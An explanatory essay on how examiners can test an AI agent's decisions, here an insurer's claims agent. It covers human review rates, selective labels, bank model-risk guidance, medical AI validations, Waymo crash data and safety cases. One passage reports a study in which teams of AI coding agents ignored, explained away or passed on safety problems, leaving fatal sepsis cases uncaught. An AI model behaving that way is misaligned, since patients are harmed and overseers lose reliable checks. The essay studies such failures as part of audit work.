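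The total can also hide a serious weakness. The reviewers might have caught 55 of 60 arithmetic mistakes but only 7 of 40 misreadings of the water-damage clause. If they misunderstand the clause the same way the agent does, reading more files will not help them catch those misreadings.

The number of errors corrected also depends on how many decisions staff review. If they review a random tenth of refusals and catch 62% of the errors in those files, they correct about 6% of all wrongful refusals. If a second reviewer also missed 38% of errors, and the two reviewers' mistakes were independent, they would both miss about 14% of the errors in the files they reviewed. A second reviewer who can see the first one's approval may catch very few additional errors.

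The examiner should plant correct decisions as well, to find out how often reviewers overturn them. If 1% of 10,000 decisions are wrong, reviewers who catch 62% of errors will fix 62 of the 100. If they also overturn 5% of the 9,900 correct decisions, they will introduce 495 new errors, and the insurer will end up with 533 wrong decisions instead of the 100 it would have had without the review.

### Loosening the checks in stages

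Utah is reducing human review of an AI prescribing system in stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* in Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026) reports that a state-approved pilot began on 5 October 2026, letting a system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The physician can therefore stop a wrong prescription before it is issued for the first 100 patients, but can only detect one afterwards for later patients.

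By the rule of three, if physicians found no errors among 100 patients, the error rate would be below about 3% with 95% confidence. With 500 patients, the limit would be 0.6%. Both figures assume that physicians notice every error. If they caught only 62%, as reviewers did in the planted-error test, the limits would be about 4.8% and 1%.

They also assume that the checks find no errors. Two errors among the first 100 patients would be consistent with an error rate of about 6%, so the move to lighter checks should depend on the results as well as the number of patients. The size of the weekly sample also matters, because at 20 decisions a week, collecting the 300 needed to rule out an error rate of 1% would take 15 weeks, and a new version of the model would restart the count.

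Staged loosening is sensible, and the short list of treatments limits the damage while the evidence builds up. But the insurer could not simply copy the numbers, because its agent decides 500 claims in half a day, and 500 claims from one day in July would include few burst pipes and probably no broken boilers.

### When the checker is another agent

Checking 1,100 decisions a day is expensive, so an insurer may be tempted to have other AI agents do it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) used five Anthropic models to test whether agents that behave well alone also do so in a team. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, and any case the program missed was fatal. In some runs a single agent did the work, and in others a project-manager agent divided it among eight coding agents running on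 the same model.

The agents had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but no program could do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the budget for the 100 test patients would cover only 14 treatments, while 28 patients had sepsis. The researchers ran each combination of model and set-up about 30 times and measured the share of sepsis cases that the program caught.

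With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the teams' programs caught about 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five. An insurer therefore cannot predict a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent or from the team's results on a different task.

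Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program for harmful results. When they found a problem, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as another agent's job. Giving agents a group chat did not reliably help, and neither did having them review each other's work, even when they were told to look for safety problems.

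The most reliable remedy combined a safety specification for the whole system, written by the project manager, with one agent responsible for meeting it and able to change any part of the work. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams' results back into the range of the single agents' results. The tasks were artificial, and Anthropic employs two of the paper's four authors, but the same mechanism is plausible in claims handling. If one agent reads the photographs, another interprets the policy and a third sends the letter, each can do its own job correctly and a frail claimant can still lose her heating.

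The examiner can test for this by planting a problem that falls between the agents' jobs, such as a medical note attached to a boiler invoice, and seeing whether any agent raises it. An agent that can change anything conflicts with the principle of least privilege, so the insurer could instead let its safety agent pause any claim and send it to a person, without giving it the power to pay, refuse or alter claims.

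## Effectiveness: were the decisions any good?

An insurer can have working controls over its claims agent and still not know how many of the agent's decisions are wrong. Suppose its managers tell the board that the agent is "97% accurate". To test that statement, an examiner would also need a ground truth (correct answers established independently of the agent), a baseline to compare the 97% with, a defined population of claims, and a cost for each kind of error.

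### How 97% accuracy can be worse than refusing nothing

Suppose 2% of the 400,000 claims are fraudulent. The agent refuses 90% of the fraudulent claims and clears 97% of the honest ones, and for simplicity it makes no other kind of mistake.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refused as fraud | 7,200 | 11,760 | 18,960 |
| Cleared | 800 | 380,240 | 381,040 |
| Total | 8,000 | 392,000 | 400,000 |

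The agent decides 387,440 claims (96.9%) correctly, but an agent that refused no claims would decide 98% correctly. Of the 18,960 claims the agent refuses as fraud, 11,760 (62%) are honest.

This happens because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, so 3% of the honest claims come to more than 90% of the fraudulent ones. Statisticians call the 90% the agent's sensitivity and the 97% its specificity. The share of its fraud refusals that really are fraud, here 38%, is its precision. If b is the base rate of fraud:

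precision = (b × sensitivity) ÷ (b × sensitivity + (1 − b) × (1 − specificity))

With the same sensitivity and specificity, precision would be 77% if a tenth of claims were fraudulent, and 97% if half were. Engineers often build a test set with equal numbers of fraudulent and honest cases, because fraud is otherwise too rare to study. They could truthfully report that 97% of the claims the agent flagged in the test were fraudulent, although most of the claims it flagged in live use would be honest. The examiner therefore has to ask what share of the test claims were fraudulent, and recalculate precision using the share in the real caseload.

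The agent in the table makes 12,560 errors, about three times the board's limit of 4,000. Suppose engineers improve it until it still catches 90% of fraud but wrongly refuses only 3,200 honest claims. It then makes 4,000 errors and meets the limit, but 31% of the claims it refuses as fraud are still honest. If the board finds that unacceptable, it needs a separate criterion, such as "at most 1 in 10 of the claims refused as fraud were honest". The agent would have to clear 99.8% of honest claims to meet that criterion while catching 90% of fraud.

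Counting errors also treats a missed fraud and a false accusation as equally bad. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes an alternative for bail decisions, which is to assign weights both to outcomes, such as a defendant failing to appear in court, and to the decision to detain someone. Suppose each missed fraud costs £1,000. Compared with refusing nothing, the original agent prevents 7,200 frauds, worth £7.2 million, but makes 11,760 wrongful refusals. If each wrongful refusal does more than about £612 of harm, refusing nothing is better.

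The result depends heavily on whose costs the calculation includes. If it included only the insurer's, the agent would score better whenever a wrongly refused claimant gave up.

Refusing nothing is also only one possible baseline. The insurer could compare the agent with its former handlers, or with a simple rule such as checking every claimant who has claimed three times in a year. It could also keep the agent but send the 18,960 suspicious claims to investigators. Because the agent is good at raising suspicions but bad at confirming them, this might be the best way to use it. It would occupy about 12 full-time staff at an hour per claim.

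### Where the correct answers come from

One source of ground truth is the panel of claims specialists, who judge each sampled claim without seeing the agent's decision. The examiner should report how often the first two specialists agreed without needing the third. If each refuses 20% of claims, they would agree on 68% of them by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for chance agreement. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If the specialists agree on 94% of claims, kappa is (0.94 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.81.

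Even a good panel makes mistakes. If its final answers are wrong on 2% of claims, a flawless agent would appear to have a 2% error rate and would fail the board's 1% limit. Managers will reasonably ask the panel to recheck the claims where it disagreed with the agent, but it should also recheck a random sample of the claims where they agreed. If it rechecks only the disagreements, every correction favours the agent, because mistakes that the panel and the agent share stay hidden.

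Specialists can share a prejudice as well as a misreading. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* argues that nobody can detect biased labels from observational data alone, because a difference between groups might be real or might come from the people who assigned the labels. If the specialists find more fraud in one postcode, the examiner cannot tell from the files alone whether fraud is more common there or the specialists are prejudiced. To test for prejudice, the examiner could give different specialists the same file with different postcodes. The examiner should also record who the specialists were and what instructions they had, much as *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* recommends for medical data.

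Recorded later outcomes, such as whether a borrower repaid or whether an investigator proved that a burglary never happened, are often stand-ins for what the examiner wants to know, although they look more objective. Health researchers, for example, sometimes use the cost of a patient's care to estimate how much care the patient needs, which understates the needs of anyone who had trouble getting treated. "Confirmed fraud" has a similar weakness if investigators look only at claims the agent flagged. They will never find the 800 frauds it missed, so its sensitivity will appear to be 100%.

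A decision can also change the outcome used to judge it. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that the outcome can be observed only for the decision that was made. If the agent pays for an urgent boiler repair and the claimant stays well, nobody can tell from her case whether a refusal would have put her in hospital.

A successful appeal is good evidence that a decision was wrong, unless the claimant won by producing a document the agent never had. Appeals are much less useful for estimating an error rate. If one in ten of the 11,760 wrongly refused claimants appeals, and all of them win, the insurer will record 1,176 errors, or 0.3% of all claims, which would look well within the board's limit. Appeals also miss most mistaken payments, because hardly anyone appeals against a payment they weren't owed.

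### When nobody sees the outcome of a refusal

A lender has to make a loan to find out whether the applicant will repay it. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the same difficulty with bail, where a judge has to release a defendant to learn whether they will return to court. The decision-maker therefore selects which cases have known outcomes, so those cases are not a random sample. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) notes that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision process that the system is meant to improve.

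The notation in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) makes the error precise. Let Y = 1 mean that an applicant would repay, X the recorded facts about the applicant, and D = 1 that a person approved the loan. The lender wants to know P(Y = 1 | X), the chance that an applicant with those facts would repay. Its records give only P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance that an applicant with those facts whom a person approved would repay.

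Suppose a branch manager lends to self-employed people only if she has known them for years. They repay well, so the records make self-employment look safe. A model trained on those records would approve self-employed strangers. Testing it on more of the manager's past loans would not reveal the problem.

Without further assumptions, the records may support only a wide range of estimates. If a lender approves 700 of 1,000 applicants and 35 default, lending to all 1,000 could have produced a default rate from 3.5%, if every refused applicant would have repaid, to 33.5%, if none would have. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise obtains only partial answers when the human decision-maker may have seen information that the algorithm lacks.

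The paper gets exact estimates by adding two assumptions. The first is that, among applicants with the same recorded facts, approval was unrelated to whether they would repay. The branch manager breaks this assumption by using her personal knowledge of the applicants. The second is that every kind of applicant had some chance of approval and some chance of refusal. An examiner who receives a single figure for a lender's "true" error rate should ask whether it depends on assumptions like these.

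Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method called contraction, which relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. Suppose a lender randomly assigns 1,000 applicants to each of two officers. The lenient officer approves 900 and the strict one approves 700, of whom 56 default. The examiner has the model rank the lenient officer's 900 borrowers by risk and removes the riskiest 200. If 35 of the remaining 700 defaulted, the model has done better than the strict officer at the same approval rate, and the examiner has used only known outcomes.

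Contraction cannot evaluate applicants whom even the lenient officer refused. It also requires several decision-makers who apply different standards to similar cases. The insurer had 91 decision-makers until it replaced them with one agent, so its old files may be more useful for contraction than its new ones.

Another partial remedy is to treat experts' decisions as correct where they are consistent, and to rely on observed outcomes elsewhere. This fills in some of the missing answers, but if all the handlers had misread the water-damage clause in the same way, their misreading would be counted as correct.

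The most direct remedy is to approve, at random, some cases that would otherwise be refused. Suppose a lender would refuse 10,000 applicants but lends to 300 of them, chosen by lottery, and 240 repay. The examiner can estimate that about 80% of the refused applicants would have repaid, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 75% to 85%. If the loans were for £2,000 each, the 60 defaults would cost at most £120,000, less the interest from everyone who repaid. The lender can reduce the cost by giving the riskiest applicants a smaller chance of being chosen, provided the examiner then gives each of their results more weight.

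The insurer would learn much less from paying a random selection of refused claims, because a fraudster who receives £1,500 doesn't then reveal the fraud. It would instead have to investigate a random selection of claims thoroughly, by visiting the house and calling the repair firm. The selection should include claims that the agent paid, to find the frauds the agent missed. In other settings, reversing decisions at random would be indefensible. For example, no hospital should withhold treatment at random from patients who appear to have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, just to find out whether the diagnosis was right.

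### How banks validate their models

Banks have long checked the models that decide who gets credit. From 2011, US supervisors' main guidance on this was a letter known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced it in April 2026. The new guidance divides validation into three components and calls for "effective challenge" throughout a model's life.

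Validators assess conceptual soundness by examining the model's design, its assumptions, the choice of data and the tests its developers ran. For a credit score, they might ask why income affects the result and whether the effect makes economic sense. Such questions are harder to answer for a language model with billions of internal settings. The Federal Reserve accepts that comparing a model with other models, or using methods that help interpret it, may be more practical than evaluating its theory. Validators of the claims agent could at least check that its instructions state the water-damage clause correctly.

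Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened. A bank might predict that 3% of a group of borrowers will default, wait a year and count the defaults. This is the most persuasive part of validation, but selective labels weaken it, since the bank can count defaults only among the people it lent to.

Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change. A fraud model trained on paper invoices may perform poorly once fraudsters use AI to generate convincing fakes.

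Effective challenge comes from people with enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing in the organisation to get them fixed. An insurer's data scientists, for example, may have the expertise but no power to delay a release. Even people who meet all three conditions usually work for the organisation they are challenging, so their conclusion isn't independent assurance for outsiders. Their work does give an external examiner evidence to test, such as the number of models they have rejected.

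SR 26-2 is looser than its predecessor, SR 11-7. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's comparison, notes that SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year and suggested ways to protect validators' independence, such as linking their pay to the quality of their work. The new guidance sets no timetable and contains much less on independence. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

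The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so when a bank uses an agent to approve loans, it oddly covers the conventional credit score the agent consults but not the agent that decides what to do with the score. The supervisors' reason is that the technology is new and changing quickly. That is a fair reason not to write detailed rules, but the four ideas above are general enough to apply to these systems too, and a bank would be sensible to apply them.

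In April the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, said the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". On 9 July the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned.

The OCC has since partly filled the gap on its own. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), which takes its title from the US administration's new name for AI, announced a framework for the agency's bank examiners on 4 November. The framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. It bases a system's risk on the consequences of failure, the authority the bank has handed over and the degree of human oversight, rather than on technical sophistication.

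According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), another law firm's summary, banks may adjust how often and how independently they validate a system, depending on how fast it changes and how much its answers vary. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. This advice is useful because an average would hide the refused boiler repairs, but the framework creates no new expectations for banks.

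The UK's equivalent is SS1/23, a supervisory statement from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority that took effect in May 2024. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the damage from a weak model. It does not exclude generative AI, and its definition of a model includes systems with qualitative outputs, so it could cover a lending agent. It applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital, so the fictional insurer is outside its scope, although the insurer's examiner could use the principles as criteria.

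### The Epic sepsis model

An episode in American hospitals shows why buyers should validate a model on their own cases. Epic, a large supplier of patient-record software, offered hospitals a model that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals used it before outsiders had published much evidence of how well it worked.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them, or about 7%. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those involved sepsis. It missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false alarms. It classified about 80% of stays correctly, while a model that never raised an alert would have classified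 about 93% correctly.

The researchers also measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

The most useful comparison was with the hospital's own doctors. Of the patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 (7%) who had not received antibiotics in time. For most of the others it flagged correctly, clinicians had already begun treatment. A test that compared the model only with the final diagnosis would have counted those flags as successes, even though they gave doctors no new information.

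Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before using it. In 2022 the company released a new version and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) found that the original model did little better than chance on predictions made before clinicians had recognised the illness. The model had apparently been picking up signs of the doctors' suspicions, such as the tests they ordered.

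The 2021 results are for an older kind of model and provide little evidence of what medical AI can do now, but the same evaluation mistake is still easy to make. For example, a supplier might show the insurer excellent results from another company's claims, where handlers had already attached notes such as "refer to fraud team" to the suspicious files.

### Microsoft's simulated cases and a test with patients

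Recent medical systems are far more capable. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians diagnosed simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

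The study avoids some of the problems described above. Each case has a known diagnosis, so no outcomes are missing, and the physicians provide a baseline on the same cases. Asking for information step by step is also closer to medical practice than answering a question that already contains every relevant fact. The gaps are much too large to attribute to chance or a few disputed diagnoses.

The simulation could not show what would happen to patients. In a clinic, people forget symptoms, contradict themselves and leave before the results arrive. Many have nothing seriously wrong, so rare disease is far less common than in a journal's collection of difficult cases, and false alarms matter more. Doctors may ignore a correct suggestion or follow a wrong one. A generalist in a hospital can also consult a specialist.

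A field test would randomly assign patients to care with or without the system and follow all of them for perhaps 90 days. It would have to include patients the system classified as healthy, because otherwise nobody would find the illnesses it missed. The researchers would count missed diagnoses, unnecessary tests, delays and deaths as well as correct answers.

Such a trial would need many more patients than the simulation needed cases. Suppose doctors now miss a serious illness in 2% of patients and the system would reduce that to 1.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the trial would need about 10,800 patients in each group. It would need more if whole clinics, rather than individual patients, switched to the system.

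The insurer can run its own field test more cheaply. It could send a random 2% of new claims (8,000 a year) to the ten handlers it has kept, and leave the rest with the agent. The specialists would judge 1,000 claims from each group without knowing whether a handler or the agent had decided them. If they found errors in 3% of the handlers' claims and 1% of the agent's, the agent's error rate would be two percentage points lower, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 3.2 points.

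## Safety: how likely is serious harm?

A field test with 1,000 claims in each group can show that the claims agent makes fewer mistakes than the handlers, but it probably won't include a single refusal that puts someone in hospital. Suppose the agent makes 4,000 errors a year, four of which endanger a life. If an update halves the total to 2,000 but doubles the life-threatening errors to eight, the board will see the error rate fall from 1% to 0.5% even though the agent has become more dangerous. A random sample of 299 of that year's decisions would have only about a 0.6% chance of including any of the eight life-threatening errors.

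Management's safety statement, which puts the chance of a death or life-threatening injury during 2027 below 1 in 100, therefore needs its own evidence.

### How many clean cases it takes

The rule of three, which auditors use for samples without errors, gives the number of decisions an examiner would need to check. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 decision in 100,000 is harmful, the examiner needs about 300,000 decisions with no harmful ones, or nine months of the insurer's claims. Showing that the rate is below 1 in a million takes 3 million decisions, or seven and a half years of claims. At 400,000 decisions a year, management's statement allows about one death or life-threatening injury in 40 million decisions, which would take 300 years of claims with no such harm to show.

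In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli found the same difficulty with aircraft software. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the first failure would take over a million years to appear, on average, when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once. Fixing bugs along the way did not solve the problem. Extrapolating from one program's history, Butler and Finelli estimated that it would need 23 fixes to become that reliable, and that finding the last of those bugs would take 340,000 years.

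They allowed an exception for slow systems that people can test much faster than real time, and the claims agent partly qualifies. If it takes a minute to decide a claim, 1,000 copies could decide 3 million test claims in about 50 hours. But Butler and Finelli point out that testers also have to check whether each answer is right. Two specialists spending five minutes each on every claim would need 500,000 hours, or about 315 years of full-time work. The insurer would also have to find 3 million realistic claims. Small variations on the same thousand burst-pipe claims would not be enough, because the agent would tend to get them all right or all wrong.

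Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out what a clean record entitles someone to expect. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the system, the chance of a further failure-free period t, after a failure-free period t₀, is:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A year without serious harm therefore gives only an even chance of another. To have a 99% chance of avoiding serious harm in 2027, the insurer would need 99 years without any, and no board could wait that long either. The figure is lower than 300 because it is based on the chance of one more year without serious harm, rather than on whether the underlying rate is below a limit.

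Other kinds of evidence add only limited confidence. If a team has built n systems and all of them met their safety target, Littlewood and Strigini's method gives a chance of (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2) that the next one will, so eight successes give 90%. Combining a good track record with a long failure-free test gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. Further testing also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause failures most often show up first. In one command-and-control system, nearly 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold.

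A repair can also introduce a new fault, and testing can rule that out only through another long run without failures. The same is true when the supplier replaces the claims agent's model.

### What driverless cars have shown since 2016

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied similar arithmetic to driverless cars. They used the rates for American drivers as benchmarks and a 95% confidence level throughout.

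| What the test has to show | Miles needed for deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Miles needed for reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if the cars have no such events | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The true rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is 20% below the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting this | 11 billion | 161 million |

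A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

Ten years later, Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has nearly reached the smallest of the mileage figures for deaths. By June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It also reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death, with about three such crashes compared with the 58 predicted by the human benchmark. Luck cannot explain the gap, even with so few crashes. If Waymo's long-run average for that distance were nine, roughly the top of the 95% confidence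 interval, the reduction would still be about 85%.

Waymo publishes its data so that others can repeat the calculation, and independent researchers have reached similar results. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It reports 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. The second figure depends partly on the researchers' judgement about which minor collisions a human driver would have reported. It also varied by city. There were 76% fewer such crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

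The improvement has also lasted as mileage has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an early comparison over 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) extended the work to 56.7 million miles, separated crashes into 11 types, and found the largest reduction at intersections.

The distance driven is now enough to support a conclusion about injuries, but not about deaths. At the national rate in Kalra and Paddock's table, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 95% standard. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test its effect on deaths. If its cars reduced deaths by 80%, it would need roughly 580 million miles for a good chance of showing the reduction.

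Much of this progress was possible because the improvement was so large. Kalra and Paddock's example assumed cars 20% better than people. Showing a 20% reduction in injuries takes about 161 million miles, while showing an 80% reduction takes only about 8 million. Waymo also got most of its miles by carrying passengers, whereas in 2016 Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Much of the evidence therefore became available only after the cars were on public roads.

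US regulators require companies to report crashes but not mileage. Only Waymo discloses its mileage voluntarily, so IIHS could not calculate crash rates for its competitors.

Waymo's figures pool many software releases and exclude motorways, so they don't establish that next month's release will be safe, or that any release is safe at 70 miles an hour. The average also doesn't show how the mix of crashes changed. Rear-end collisions make up about 17% of the injury crashes that Waymo's human benchmark predicts, but 53% of those its cars had, because other types fell much further.

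An insurer would find this hard to copy. Police record car crashes, but nobody records that a patient deteriorated because an insurer refused a claim, and nobody knows how often human claims handlers caused such harm. The insurer could instead count something more common, such as wrongful refusals of urgent claims, whether or not anyone came to harm. This would give it enough events to use, but it would still have to estimate how often a wrongful refusal leads to harm.

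### How a safety case works

Waymo uses a safety framework and a safety case, rather than its crash record, to approve new software. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Waymo later uses the crash record to check whether the argument was right. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and industries from aerospace to healthcare have since adopted them.

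Suppose the insurer's board is considering letting the claims agent handle travel claims after all. Some are urgent, because a hospital abroad may want the insurer to guarantee payment before treating a customer. The insurer begins by identifying hazards, which are potential sources of harm. Here the hazard is that the agent wrongly refuses a guarantee and the hospital delays treatment.

The top claim is the conclusion that the safety case has to support. The insurer might choose this one:

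> During 2027, the chance that the agent causes a death or life-threatening injury by wrongly refusing urgent medical costs is below 1 in 200.

This would use up half of the 1 in 100 that management's safety statement allows for all the agent's decisions. The insurer then states the conditions under which the claim holds: this version of the agent, guarantees of up to £2,000, about 4,000 urgent requests a year, and a helpline staffed day and night. If any of these change, someone has to revisit the argument.

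The sub-claims come next, and together they must establish the top claim. In this design, software looks for urgent requests and sends them to a nurse, so the only urgent requests the agent decides are those the software misses. A defeater is a reason part of the argument could fail.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The software misses at most 1 in 1,000 urgent requests | 3,000 test requests, none missed | The test requests were in English, and many real ones are not |
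| The agent wrongly refuses at most 1 in 10 of those it receives | 29 urgent test requests, none refused | Requests that confuse the software may confuse the agent too |
| The helpline fails to reverse at most 1 in 10 wrongful refusals in time | 29 unannounced drills, all successful | An unconscious patient cannot ring the helpline |
| At most 1 in 20 of the resulting delays causes a death or life-threatening injury | The judgement of emergency doctors | The doctors had a delay of a few hours in mind, not a whole weekend |

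The expected number of deaths and life-threatening injuries in the year is 4,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.002 (1 in 500), which is comfortably within the limit. Breaking up the claim has reduced the evidence needed from 600 clean years to about 3,060 tests and some medical advice.

The saving depends on the stages failing independently, and two of the defeaters are reasons to doubt that they do. If the requests that the software misses are the strangest ones, the agent might refuse half of them. If half of those patients are too ill to ring, or have nobody to ring for them, the helpline will also fail half the time. The chance is then about 1 in 20, ten times the limit, even though every test result in the table is genuine. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same problem with backup software. Even when separate teams write the versions, inputs that are difficult for one tend to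 be difficult for the others. The examiner should therefore test the agent and the helpline on the kinds of request that the software is likely to miss.

Three tests at 95% confidence also leave up to a 15% chance that at least one limit is wrong. Larger samples would reduce this, but they would not make the failures less likely to occur together.

A better response is to change the system. As Feakins and colleagues explain, safety engineers try to eliminate a hazard first, and reduce its likelihood or severity only if they can't. The insurer could let the agent approve medical costs but never refuse them, and have the software pass anything it doesn't approve to a nurse. If the agent approves 90% of the 4,000 requests, nurses would see about one a day. The insurer would no longer need to show that the agent's refusals are sound, only that nurses respond quickly and that medical requests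 don't end up in another category, as could happen with a claim for lost luggage if the bag contained the claimant's insulin.

Some risk will remain. British safety regulation generally requires organisations to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means they may stop only when the cost of a further precaution would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The safety case should record which precautions the insurer rejected, such as a second nurse at night, and who accepted the remaining risk.

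### The York methods

The University of York has published two methods for building such arguments for systems that learn from data. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), published in 2021, covers a single machine-learning component. It has six stages: defining the component's role in the wider system, setting its safety requirements, and then justifying the data, training, testing and deployment. Each stage comes with a template for the argument.

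The software that spots urgent requests shows how the stages connect. The insurer wants no patient to wait because of a wrongful refusal. The software must therefore miss at most 1 urgent request in 1,000. This in turn requires data with enough requests in each language, along with handwritten notes and poor scans. An examiner can check at each stage whether the lower requirement is enough to meet the higher one.

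AMLAS works well for a component that the insurer trains itself, but poorly for the agent's language model, because the supplier chose the training data and the insurer cannot justify choices it did not see.

SACE, or Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments, followed in 2022 and covers the whole system. It has eight stages, including defining the operating context, finding hazardous scenarios, and managing what happens when the system leaves the conditions its designers planned for. For example, the insurer would have to consider an earthquake that produces 500 hospital requests in one evening, even though its nurses normally see one a day. For a delegated decision system, SACE is probably the better starting point, with AMLAS for any parts the insurer has trained.

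### Defeaters and confidence

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby propose a stricter way of arguing in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They want each step to be deductive as far as possible, so that if the sub-claims are true, the claim above them must be too. Evidence has to pass a threshold before it can support a claim. The people building the case must also search for defeaters thoroughly enough to persuade readers that new information is unlikely to overturn the case.

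One way to weigh evidence is to compare how likely it would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Suppose the software misses either 1 urgent request in 10,000, which would be acceptable, or 1 in 500, which would not. The good version would get through 3,000 test requests without a miss 74% of the time, and the bad version 0.25% of the time. A clean result is therefore about 300 times as likely with the good version. With only ten test requests, it would be about 1.02 times as likely, which makes ten clean tests almost worthless as evidence.

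*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, such as a log showing that the agent refused to cover treatment for a heart attack in March. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim, such as the fact that all the test requests were in English. In that case the claim might still be true, but the insurer needs better evidence for it.

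*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes three perspectives used in Assurance 2.0 to assess a case. The positive perspective covers whether the argument and evidence support the claim. The negative perspective involves looking for defeaters and trying to resolve them. The residual perspective covers unresolved defeaters, which someone has to accept before the case is complete.

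A board would learn more from a short list of the unresolved defeaters than from any score. One method reports the number of resolved defeaters out of the total, such as 11 out of 12, but does not define how much each resolved defeater should add to confidence. The insurer could raise its score by splitting one easy defeater into five, and the unresolved defeater might be the one about the unconscious patient. Bloomfield and Rushby tie confidence to the severity of defeaters as well as their number. This is better, but severity is still a matter of judgement.

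### How AI developers have used safety cases

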